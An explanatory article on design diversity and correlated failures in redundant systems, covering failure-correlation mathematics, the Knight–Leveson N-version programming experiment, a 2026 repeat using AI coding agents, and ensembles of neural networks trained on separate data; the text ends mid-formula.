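# Separate training data and separate development teams for redundant neural networks

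## Why redundant networks fail together

A redundant system has more components than its task requires, so that it still works when one of them fails. Redundancy suits hardware well because parts wear out at different times, but it does little against design mistakes, because identical copies of a flawed program all give the same wrong answer to the same input. Builders of critical software therefore began having separate teams write their own programs to the same requirements. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the flight-control software of the Airbus A320 as an example. Engineers now apply the idea to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical weights until they fit labelled examples.

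Suppose a car has one forward camera and two neural networks that detect pedestrians. Both networks receive every image, and the car brakes if either detects a person. Each network is a channel, meaning one of several redundant networks that do the same task in one system. If one channel misses a pedestrian, the other can still stop the car, but false alarms are more frequent because either channel can raise one. A system with three or more channels can instead take a majority vote, which is the output that more than half of the channels give. The two-channel system fails when both channels are wrong on the same input, which is called a coincident failure.

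Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested a similar arrangement in the driving simulator Carla, sending the image from one camera to as many as five detectors. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on about 19% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which come from the same family of designs, were wrong together on 14.5%. Pairing YOLOv8n instead with RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, reduced the shared errors to 9.6%. All five detectors were wrong together on 4.4%, and no voting rule can correct an error that every channel makes.

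A builder who wants the channels to fail on different images can train them on separate image collections. Different annotators can draw the boxes that mark pedestrians in those images, perhaps under different instructions. Different people can also choose the network design, clean the data and decide when a network is good enough. A mistake in anything the channels share can affect both. For example, if both learned from a collection without night scenes, or from annotations that skip people behind glass, both would be weakened in the same way.

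"Separate images" can mean two things. In a random partition, the builder shuffles one dataset and splits it into non-overlapping parts (shards), one for each channel. In a partition by source, each channel gets data collected at different places, at different times or by different people, so one network might learn from Munich in winter and the other from Phoenix in summer. The channels share no training examples under either method, but the effect on the hard cases differs.

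### How much a small correlation costs

Suppose each channel is wrong on a share p of all inputs, its failure rate. Let F₁ equal 1 on the inputs where the first channel is wrong and 0 on the rest, and define F₂ likewise for the second channel. Both of these indicators have mean p and variance p(1−p). The mean of their product is the probability that both channels fail, so their covariance is P(both fail) − p². The failure correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two indicators, which means this covariance divided by p(1−p). Rearranging gives

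P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p).

Two channels that each fail with probability p fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the channels fail independently, ρ is zero and only p² remains. With p = 0.001, or one error in a thousand inputs, independent channels fail together once in a million inputs. With ρ = 0.01, a correlation that would be negligible in most fields, the second term is 0.00000999, about ten times the first, and the channels fail together about eleven times in a million. The second term exceeds the first once ρ is greater than roughly p, so more reliable channels need a lower correlation to keep joint failures near the independent rate.

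Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1−p), the share of one channel's failures on which the other channel also fails. This shared-failure fraction is close to ρ when failures are rare. With a correlation of 0.6, the second channel therefore works correctly in only about four in ten of the cases where the first fails.

Developers of driverless cars want independent networks mainly because they would reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how much driving it would take to demonstrate better-than-human safety directly. In their most favourable scenario, the perception system may cause at most one fatal accident in five billion kilometres. With two independent networks, testers would only need to demonstrate that each fails no more often than the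 square root of the target probability, about once in 70,000 kilometres. This would reduce the test data by a factor of nearly 29,000. But if two networks that each just meet the relaxed target have a failure correlation of 0.01, their joint failure rate, by the formula above, is some 700 times the limit. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 between their own image classifiers.

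### Eckhardt and Lee: hard inputs are enough

It is not obvious why the failures of two networks should be correlated if their development teams never spoke and their training sets had no images in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained the equivalent puzzle for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, and their argument does not depend on anything specific to human-written programs.

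The probability model starts from the population of all programs that a development process could produce, and treats building a program as drawing one at random from that population. For a neural network, the process would fix where the data come from, how annotators label them, and how training proceeds, while chance would determine the initial weights and which examples end up in the training set. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of possible networks that would fail on a given input x, which is also the probability that a network produced by the process fails on x.

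Draw two networks independently. On the fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the draws are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². So far there is full independence. In use, however, nobody knows which input comes next, and the system's failure rate is an average over inputs. A single network's failure rate is the mean p = E[θ], while the joint failure rate is the mean of the squares:

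P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Two independently built networks therefore fail independently only if practically all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. A fair random choice sets the condition for both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, although neither toss influences the other.

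The gap is far larger when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of camera images are hard (a dark coat at night, a child half behind a parked van) and that each network fails on any one of them with probability θ = 0.5. On the other 99%, θ = 0.001. The failure rate of one network is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.006. If failures were independent, both networks would fail on about 0.000036 of images. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.0025, which is some 70 times as many.

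Hard images are only 1% of the total but account for about 83% of a network's failures. So when the first network fails, the image is probably a hard one, and the second network's chance of failing rises from 0.6% to about 42%. Setting the two formulas for joint failure equal gives ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1−p)), which is 0.41 here. All of this correlation arises without any contact between the developers.

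Adding channels helps less than it would if failures were independent. On an input where θ = 0.5, a majority vote is wrong half the time however many channels vote, and where θ is above 0.5, each added pair of channels makes a wrong majority more likely. In the pedestrian example, a majority vote among three networks fails on about 0.5% of images, which is barely better than the 0.6% for a single network. If failures were independent, the vote would fail on only 0.01%. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a much milder case, in which 99% of inputs caused no failures and the hardest inputs caused at most a tenth of the programs to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty across inputs because nobody had measured one.

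These figures are averages over all the pairs a process might produce. A particular pair can do better or worse, and may even have no failures in common. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the model cannot be used to certify any given system, and that estimating θ(x) would require many independently developed programs. This estimation is somewhat easier with neural networks because one team can retrain the same design many times, but repeating the work of whole teams and data-collection campaigns is no less expensive.

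The difficulty θ(x) depends on the process as well as the input. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed how much this matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Methods that allowed only for each model's overall accuracy found strong excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues also allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of that agreement disappeared and some of it turned slightly negative. Yet when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation shrank to noise, because a weakness shared by similar models can't be told apart from a hard question when only those models are compared. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies.

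A coincident failure does the same harm to a pedestrian whatever its cause, but the builder needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Sun glare that wipes out half the image will make any network that depends on the camera fail, whatever data it was trained on. An image that is hard only for networks trained on dry roads may be easy for a network whose training data included snow.

### Littlewood and Miller: two processes with different hard inputs

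Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover that second kind of difficulty. They let the two channels come from different processes, A and B, with difficulty functions θA and θB. On a fixed input the channels still fail independently, now with joint probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

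If the two processes have the same difficulty function, the covariance is Var(θ) and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent channels would.

If the pedestrian example has two processes, 1% of images are still hard for each, with the same probabilities as before, but the two sets of hard images only partly overlap.

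| Share of A's hard images that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the independent figure | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.0025 | 70 | 0.41 |
| half | 0.0013 | 35 | 0.20 |
| a tenth | 0.00026 | 7 | 0.04 |
| none | 0.000011 | 0.3 | −0.004 |

Joint failures fall almost in proportion to the overlap, but they stay above the rate expected from independent failures until the overlap has nearly gone. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply this model to image classifiers and state that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures. This claim is too strong, because the two middle rows have different difficulty functions and clearly positive correlations. Their warning against confusing independent development with diversity of design is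 better founded, because independent developers can make the same choices. They add that in deep learning many of these choices are not explicit human decisions but follow from the architecture, the data and the optimisation method.

Negative correlation between failures is possible in practice as well as in theory, but there is little evidence for it. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which separate programmers wrote the same program. The covariance was negative in another experiment, but that one used deliberately seeded errors and was, in their view, rather contrived. The possible benefit is also limited, because a joint failure rate cannot fall below zero. If two channels each fail with probability 0.001, the correlation between their failures can never be below about −0.001, although it can rise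 towards 1.

A pair of channels built by different processes, A and B, fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so E[θAθB] cannot exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. The mixed pair can still do worse than the better of the other two. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who has a good method A and looks for a very different method B. If B's programs are much less reliable, they may fail often enough on A's hard inputs to make the mixed pair worse than two A programs. The same could happen to a builder who finds an unusual source of images for the second channel but gets too few images, or poor ones. The guarantee does not hold for majority votes among three channels, and Littlewood and colleagues report constructed cases in which mixing methods makes the vote less reliable.

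### What a partition can and cannot change

Two networks that learn from the same images have one more reason to fail together, which neither model includes in its basic form. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) analysed the software counterpart, in which testers debug two programs with either one shared set of test cases or two independently chosen sets. Popov and Littlewood suggest that their mathematics should also apply to other things that developments have in common, and it carries over to training data with little change. If ξ(x,t) is the probability that a network trained on dataset t fails on input x, then the difficulty θ(x) is the average of ξ(x,t) over all the datasets that the process might have drawn. With independently drawn datasets, two networks both fail on x with probability θ(x)². With one shared dataset, the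 probability is θ(x)² plus the variance of ξ(x,t) across datasets, because a chance gap in the shared data weakens both networks.

A random partition removes that extra variance. If the original dataset is a random sample from some source, its shards are independent samples from that source. But the shards still share the same roads, cameras and annotators, so both channels keep the same difficulty function and Var(θ) does not change.

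In the pedestrian example, suppose that failure on each hard image depended entirely on the training data, so that half of the possible datasets produced networks that always fail on it and half produced networks that never do. Two networks trained on the same dataset would then fail together on about 0.5% of all images. Training them on separate random shards would cut this to 0.25%, still 70 times the rate if their failures were independent. This is the assumption most favourable to splitting the data. If failure on the hard images depended on the random initial weights instead, splitting the data would have no benefit.

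Splitting the data also leaves each network with fewer training examples, which may raise θ on every input. Popov and Littlewood found a similar trade-off in software testing. When test cases are expensive to write but cheap to run, it may be better to merge the two test sets and run every test on both programs, because the gain in each program's reliability can outweigh the loss of diversity. Training images are often similar, since they are costly to collect and label but cheap to reuse.

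Splitting the training data by source can make θA differ from θB, which a random split cannot do. A network trained on images of snowy streets may correctly handle images that its partner gets wrong, and the more often this happens, the lower the covariance. The size of the reduction depends on why the images are hard. If an image is hard because the pedestrian occupies only twelve dim pixels, training on data from another city will not help much.

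Separate teams might also change the difficulty function through their choices of data, labels and design. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, regard separation between development efforts as the basic step, to which a project can add different tools, notations, specifications or test methods. They could not say how much any of these would reduce joint failures. A difference between teams helps only if it leads to different mistakes, the mistakes lead to different faults, and the faults cause failures on different inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. By that standard, a second team that downloads the same public dataset and starts from the same pretrained network probably differs too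 little from the first to reduce those faults much.

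## Separate programmers, and separate AI coding agents, writing the same program

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several groups each write a program from the same specification without contact with one another. The programs, called versions, run side by side on the same inputs, and a majority vote usually chooses the output. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent programming would greatly reduce the chance of the same fault appearing in two versions.

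Several systems and proposals came to depend on the conjecture that separately written programs do not tend to be wrong on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a pair in the Gothenburg railway system that turned signals red whenever their results differed. Some engineers proposed running two versions on huge numbers of test inputs and treating matching results as correct, so that they would not have to work out the right answers by hand. Others argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference.

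### Twenty-seven students and a missile-defence program

Knight and Leveson gave one programming task to nine students at the University of Virginia, where Knight taught, and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, where Leveson taught. All were graduate students or final-year undergraduates, and their work experience in computing ranged from none to more than ten years. Each student wrote a version alone in Pascal, under instructions not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson took questions only by e-mail, to avoid giving hints in conversation, and when a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone.

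The task, called the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and evaluates fifteen geometric conditions. One condition, for example, is true if at least one set of three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the fifteen answers, using rules that vary from input to input, to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including the intermediate results. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 differed from the output of a trusted reference program, or if the version crashed.

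Knight and Leveson tried to keep trivial causes of agreement out of the results. They removed ambiguities that another research group had run into when using the specification earlier. They supplied a function that compares numbers to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each version had to pass an acceptance test on its own set of 200 random cases, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all the versions.

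The accepted versions then ran on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson equated this with about twenty years of service, assuming that the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes. Six of the 27 versions never failed. Twenty-three, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson took the observed failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and worked out how often two or more versions would fail together by chance. The probabilities that no version fails on an input, and that exactly one does, are

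P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

which leaves 1 − P₀ − P₁ for a coincident failure. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repeat, puts the prediction at about 127 inputs in the million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. That is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On 551 of the inputs two versions failed together, and on two inputs eight did.

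Programmers on opposite sides of the country still wrote versions that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and a version written at Irvine failed on all of those and 613 more. Two independent versions with the same failure rates would be expected to share less than one failure. The failure correlation for this pair is 0.59, about what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers. Other pairs shared no failures. One Irvine version failed 260 times, but never on an input where a Virginia version also failed.

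### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the rest were slips. One student typed the index i where the formula needed j, which made the program fail 1,297 times.

The shared faults were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at six significant digits, because the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees. This fault made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it produced only eight coincident failures. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first version failed on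 all 37 of the inputs that the second did. The same mistake can therefore cause very different amounts of overlap between versions' failures, depending on the code around it.

Conversely, Brilliant and colleagues found apparently different logical errors that made versions fail together. They concluded that some special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function is high on these inputs, and comparing the programmers' individual mistakes would not reveal them.

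Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the large share of common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others. Or programmers may also make many individual mistakes, but compilers and tests catch most of those and leave the common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, better testing makes each version more reliable but raises the proportion of its remaining failures that other versions share.

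### The critics and the reply

Most of the published criticism came from Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of N-version programming as a disciplined process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered each.

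They answered the criticism that the programs were poor and 200 test cases far too few by saying that the students had already tested their own work and that the acceptance test only screened versions for the experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007, lower than any published for a UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They accepted that students are not professionals, a weakness common to all the university experiments. But one participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience had made faults that caused failures correlated with those in the program of a student who had no professional experience.

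The critics also had their own result from UCLA, where six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that a voting system depends on whether failures coincide, which a count of identical faults does not measure, and that nobody had tested the six programs for independence. They also pointed out that later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair. These numbers are small, but we would expect them if testing removes individual slips faster than shared misconceptions.

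Avizienis and Lyu considered the Launch Interceptor problem too small to leave room for diversity, since its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the 64-page specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the teams less freedom to differ. The six-page specification stated only what the program should compute.

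Only a controlled comparison could settle whether a stricter process would reduce coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson knew of none. The closest evidence counts against the critics. A group led by David Eckhardt, which included Kelly, tested twenty programs written at four universities using a method closely related to UCLA's, and again found that failures were not independent.

Voting reduced failures in both experiments. In the 1986 data, single versions failed at an average rate of 0.0007 and majority votes of three at 0.00004, a nearly twentyfold reduction. In the twenty-program experiment, the rates were 0.006 and 0.0002, a thirtyfold reduction. But if the 1986 versions had failed independently, the rate for majority votes would have been about 0.000001, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. Knight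 and Leveson advised deferring N-version programming in crucial systems whose reliability analysis rests on independence.

### The same specification, given to AI coding agents

N-version programming remained rare outside safety-critical systems, largely because N programs cost about N times as much as one. Coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and correct their own errors, have removed most of that cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. Running inside five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 language models each wrote one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. Every agent received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and the number-comparison function, but no suggested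 algorithm.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. All six Cursor versions passed, as did 13 of 15 from Claude Code, 11 of 15 from Codex, 8 of 15 from Gemini and 10 of 18 from OpenCode. Python had the highest pass rate, at 18 of 23, and Pascal the lowest, at 13 of 23.

The 48 accepted versions then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 29 standard deviations more than the 115.36 expected if versions failed independently. The table compares these results with those of 1986. The 1986 averages and the figures for votes under independence were calculated from the published counts.

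| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same vote under independence | about 1 | about 0.3 |

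The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but voting improved the agents' programs much less. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is worthwhile.

The averages overstate the benefit of voting, however. One version failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting that one program. Among the other 47 versions, which average about 173 failures each, voting removes only about a quarter of the failures. The 1986 data had a similar outlier, but voting still removes roughly nine-tenths of the failures in the students' programs when that version is excluded.

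Ron and colleagues also emphasise that 11,844 of the groups never failed. In 10,296 of these, at least two of the three members never failed on their own, so the vote could not fail however correlated the versions were. In the remaining 7,000 groups, at least two members were fallible, but different failure patterns protected 1,548 of them (22%) from any failure across the million inputs.

Using different programming languages did very little to prevent versions from failing together. Two or more Python versions failed together on 419 inputs, and the number was also 419 for Rust and for Pascal. Only 429 inputs caused any coincident failure, so these must be nearly the same inputs for each language. Ron and colleagues also calculated the failure correlation for every pair in which both versions failed at least once. Of the 146 such pairs written in different languages, 81 had a correlation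 of exactly 1, meaning that both versions failed on the same inputs.

Using different agent systems reduced the correlation slightly. The correlation was exactly 1 for 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%) and for 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%). It was zero or negative for 12% of the same-system pairs and 32% of the others. But choosing Codex would have improved reliability more, because none of its eleven accepted versions ever failed. The experiment has only one version from each combination of system, model and language, so it cannot show how much these results would change on a second run.

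Most of the common failures came from one geometric test. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points, chosen at given spacings in the list, fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line, so they reported that points did not fit when they did. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions from several agent systems.

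A smaller group of failures involved angles. The specification allows measuring an angle clockwise or anticlockwise, on the grounds that the choice doesn't affect the conditions. This is true with exact numbers, but when comparisons are limited to six digits, the two directions give different results in very close cases. The versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured angles in the opposite direction from the reference program. The students' cosine fault, forty years earlier, also involved comparing angles at limited precision.

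Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the angle errors, because the specification allowed two methods that are not equivalent. It fits the circle errors less well, because the specification was clearly about whether the points can be contained in a circle, and the versions solved that problem incorrectly. A clearer specification might have prevented the angle errors, but the circle errors could still occur under any wording that left the method to the programmer.

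### Which kind of variation helps

One specification with a notorious trap may not be typical. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models each wrote five solutions to every problem for each combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the solutions that failed any of three basic tests, about 41%, and ran the rest on roughly thirty tests per problem, two-thirds of them edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size.

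Voting raised the share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 for single solutions to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues divided this gain by the gain that voting would have produced if the solutions had failed independently at their observed rates. The ratio was 0.43 for three solutions and 0.44 for five, so adding two more solutions did not bring the system closer to the gain expected from independent failures.

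They then compared groups whose members had something in common with groups whose members differed.

| What the three solutions share or vary | Fraction of the independent gain, shared | Fraction of the independent gain, varied |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three solutions and 0.69 with five. Their failures overlapped least, and choosing such a pair requires measuring the overlap beforehand.

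No mixture outperformed the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of its problems without error, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. Littlewood and colleagues described this situation for a manager with one good method and one worse one. The models were not the strongest available in mid-2026, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

The comparison with independence treats every test as equally hard for a given solution, so part of the shortfall comes from some tests being harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases for this reason, and found that failures overlapped more on the edge cases. They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, which would look like diversity to anyone comparing only test results. Most of the 34 had the same flaw.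 They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how values were arranged within it.

### From specifications to training data

Separate programmers seldom mistype the same index, so voting works well against slips. It works much less well when the specification is easy to misread, or when most people and most language models get a problem wrong in the same way. The share of the remaining faults due to each of these two causes varies between experiments. Knight and Leveson believed that none of their common faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes twenty programs in which researchers identified 61 faults, seven of them similar across versions. Most of the seven were trivial, but the two difficult ones both resulted from ambiguities in the specification.

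Giving each team its own specification might remove this cause, but there is little evidence on how well that works. Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much a common specification contributes to common mistakes. Kelly and Avizienis came close to one in 1983. They used three specifications, each in a different notation, and still found 21 related faults. As Knight and Leveson noted, one person had written all three specifications, so they were independent only in form.

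For a neural network, the labelled examples serve as the specification. The network learns what counts as a pedestrian from boxes that annotators drew by following a labelling guide. If the guide does not mention people in wheelchairs, and most annotators leave them out, every network trained on those labels will tend to miss them, whatever its architecture and whichever random shard of the data it learned from.

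Sharing a dataset probably makes networks' errors more alike than sharing a specification makes programmers' errors. Knight and Leveson placed no limit on reference sources, so a student unsure about enclosing circles could consult a geometry book. A network trained from scratch has only its training examples to learn from.

The labels also determine what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that a fault common to all 27 versions and the reference program would have gone unnoticed, though they thought such a fault very unlikely. The risk is more serious for networks, because developers often take test images from the same labelled collection as training images. If the labelling guide omitted wheelchair users and the test images were labelled under it, both networks would be scored as correct each time they missed one.

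A longer, more precise guide would remove some of these gaps, but it would not make small, dark figures easier to see, just as clear wording did not stop the agents from using the wrong circle. A second guide, written by different people, could keep the two channels from sharing the same omission. The channels would then sometimes disagree because their guides define a pedestrian differently, and the system would need a rule for those cases even if both networks had learned their labels perfectly.

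## Nine separate training sets for a ship's engine monitor

By the early 1990s, N-version programming was known to have two drawbacks. Every extra version needed its own programmers, and the versions still failed together. Neural networks seemed to offer a way around both problems. Partridge and Sharkey (1994), in *Neural computing for software reliability*, attributed the shared faults to difficult inputs that all programmers tend to misunderstand in the same way. Nobody designs a trained network's behaviour directly, so they hoped that networks trained in different ways would not share such faults. Extra networks also took very little of anyone's working time, because retraining mainly uses computer time. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, returned to this argument and considered running hundreds of networks at once.

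Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, applied the idea to a monitor for a ship's diesel engine. They wanted to know what a builder should vary between networks to make them fail on different inputs.

### Why the data should matter more than the starting weights

Many functions fit the same training examples but give different outputs for other inputs, so each trained network is in effect a guess at the function its builder wanted. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that the examples largely determine this guess. Two networks that start from different weights but learn the same examples will usually arrive at the same function, and so make the same mistakes. The number of hidden units, which sit between a network's inputs and outputs, may determine whether it can learn the examples at all, but Sharkey and Sharkey expected it to have little effect on which function a successful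 network learns.

Their evidence on starting weights came from an earlier experiment, which *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) also describes. The experimenters spaced the starting weights around a circle and trained each network on the same small logic problem. The networks differed in how long they took to learn and in whether they learned at all, but the successful ones made very similar errors. The paper also cites Derek Partridge's experiments on artificial datasets of more than 150,000 examples, where random starting weights were the least effective source of diversity, behind the type of network, the structure of the training set and the number of hidden units. If that list is in order of effect, it supports the Sharkeys on starting weights and network size but ranks the type of network above the data.

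Partridge and Yates (1997) gave starting weights more importance. In *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, they considered a network's test accuracy highly sensitive to how training begins, which was why developers usually trained several networks and kept the best.

### The engine and its 243 networks

A marine engineer can judge combustion by comparing diagrams of cylinder pressure with ideal ones. The engine project aimed to build a network that would check every engine cycle and warn of faults immediately, before they compounded into a breakdown. A simulator supplied the pressure and temperature inside a cylinder, and the network had to identify which of three conditions they came from: fuel injected too late, fuel injected too early, or ideal combustion.

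Sharkey and Sharkey set aside 314 examples for testing and another 100 for a second test. They also randomly drew nine training sets of 150 examples, 50 for each condition, with no example in more than one set. On each training set, they trained one network from each of nine sets of starting weights. They did this first with pressure data, then with temperature data, then with both, producing 243 networks in total.

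On average, the pressure networks were right on 98.33% of the 314 test cases, which is about five errors each. The best scored 99.4%, with two errors, and the worst scored 96.8%, with ten.

The table gives the failure correlations among the pressure networks. Each average covers the 36 published correlations in its group. The last column shows how many errors two networks would share at that correlation if each made five.

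| Pressure networks compared | Lowest | Average | Highest | Shared errors out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different starting weights | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 4.6 to 5 |
| Different shards | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.9 to 4.5 |

In their text, Sharkey and Sharkey give 0.871 as the highest correlation between two shards, but their table lists 0.902 for the third and seventh.

These correlations rest on very few failures. If two networks each fail on five of 314 cases, the correlation is −0.02 when they share no failures and rises by about 0.2 with each engine cycle on which both fail, reaching 1 when they share all five. The lowest correlation in the table corresponds to about one shared failure, and the average for different shards corresponds to fewer than three.

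The last column contains fractions because the published figures cannot all describe single pairs. If no network makes more than ten errors, two networks whose failures are not identical can have a correlation of at most 0.95. Most of the figures for networks trained on the same data are higher, so they must combine several networks. Sharkey and Sharkey say they compared groups of nine when the networks used different measurements, but they do not explain the calculation for the two comparisons in the table.

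Even so, any two networks trained on the same data are more strongly correlated than any two trained on different shards. On these 314 cases, the training data clearly mattered more than the starting weights. The size of the data's effect is less certain, because all the figures depend on the same few difficult engine cycles. The four lowest correlations all involve the sixth shard. Without it, the average for different shards rises from 0.54 to 0.60, so part of the apparent benefit of splitting the data came from one unusual draw.

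By Popov and Littlewood's reasoning, separate random shards remove only the correlation that comes from chance gaps in shared data. If the published figures behave like ordinary failure correlations, those gaps accounted for 0.42 of the original 0.96 correlation. The remaining 0.54 is not far below the 0.59 between Knight and Leveson's Virginia and Irvine programs.

### Two reservations about plain splitting

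Sharkey and Sharkey did not recommend random splitting as the best way to get diverse networks. One reason was that networks trained on different samples from the same collection can learn the same function, since random sampling does nothing to make the functions differ. Two networks trained on different engine cycles may still place the boundary between late and ideal injection in the same wrong position. The correlation of 0.90 between two shards with no example in common fits this explanation.

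They also expected smaller training sets to make each network less accurate, and so more likely to fail on the same cases as the others. Shared failures are almost unavoidable when networks are wrong on half of the cases, but there is little room for them when the networks are wrong on only 0.5%. Tumer and Ghosh (1996) had run into the same problem in *Error Correlation and Error Reduction in Ensemble Classifiers*, where small samples took away part of the benefit of combining networks trained on different sets.

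A formula from Tumer and Ghosh's framework, which Brown and colleagues set out, makes the trade-off explicit. It applies to M equally accurate networks whose estimated probabilities a system averages:

E(system) = E(single) × (1 + δ(M − 1)) / M

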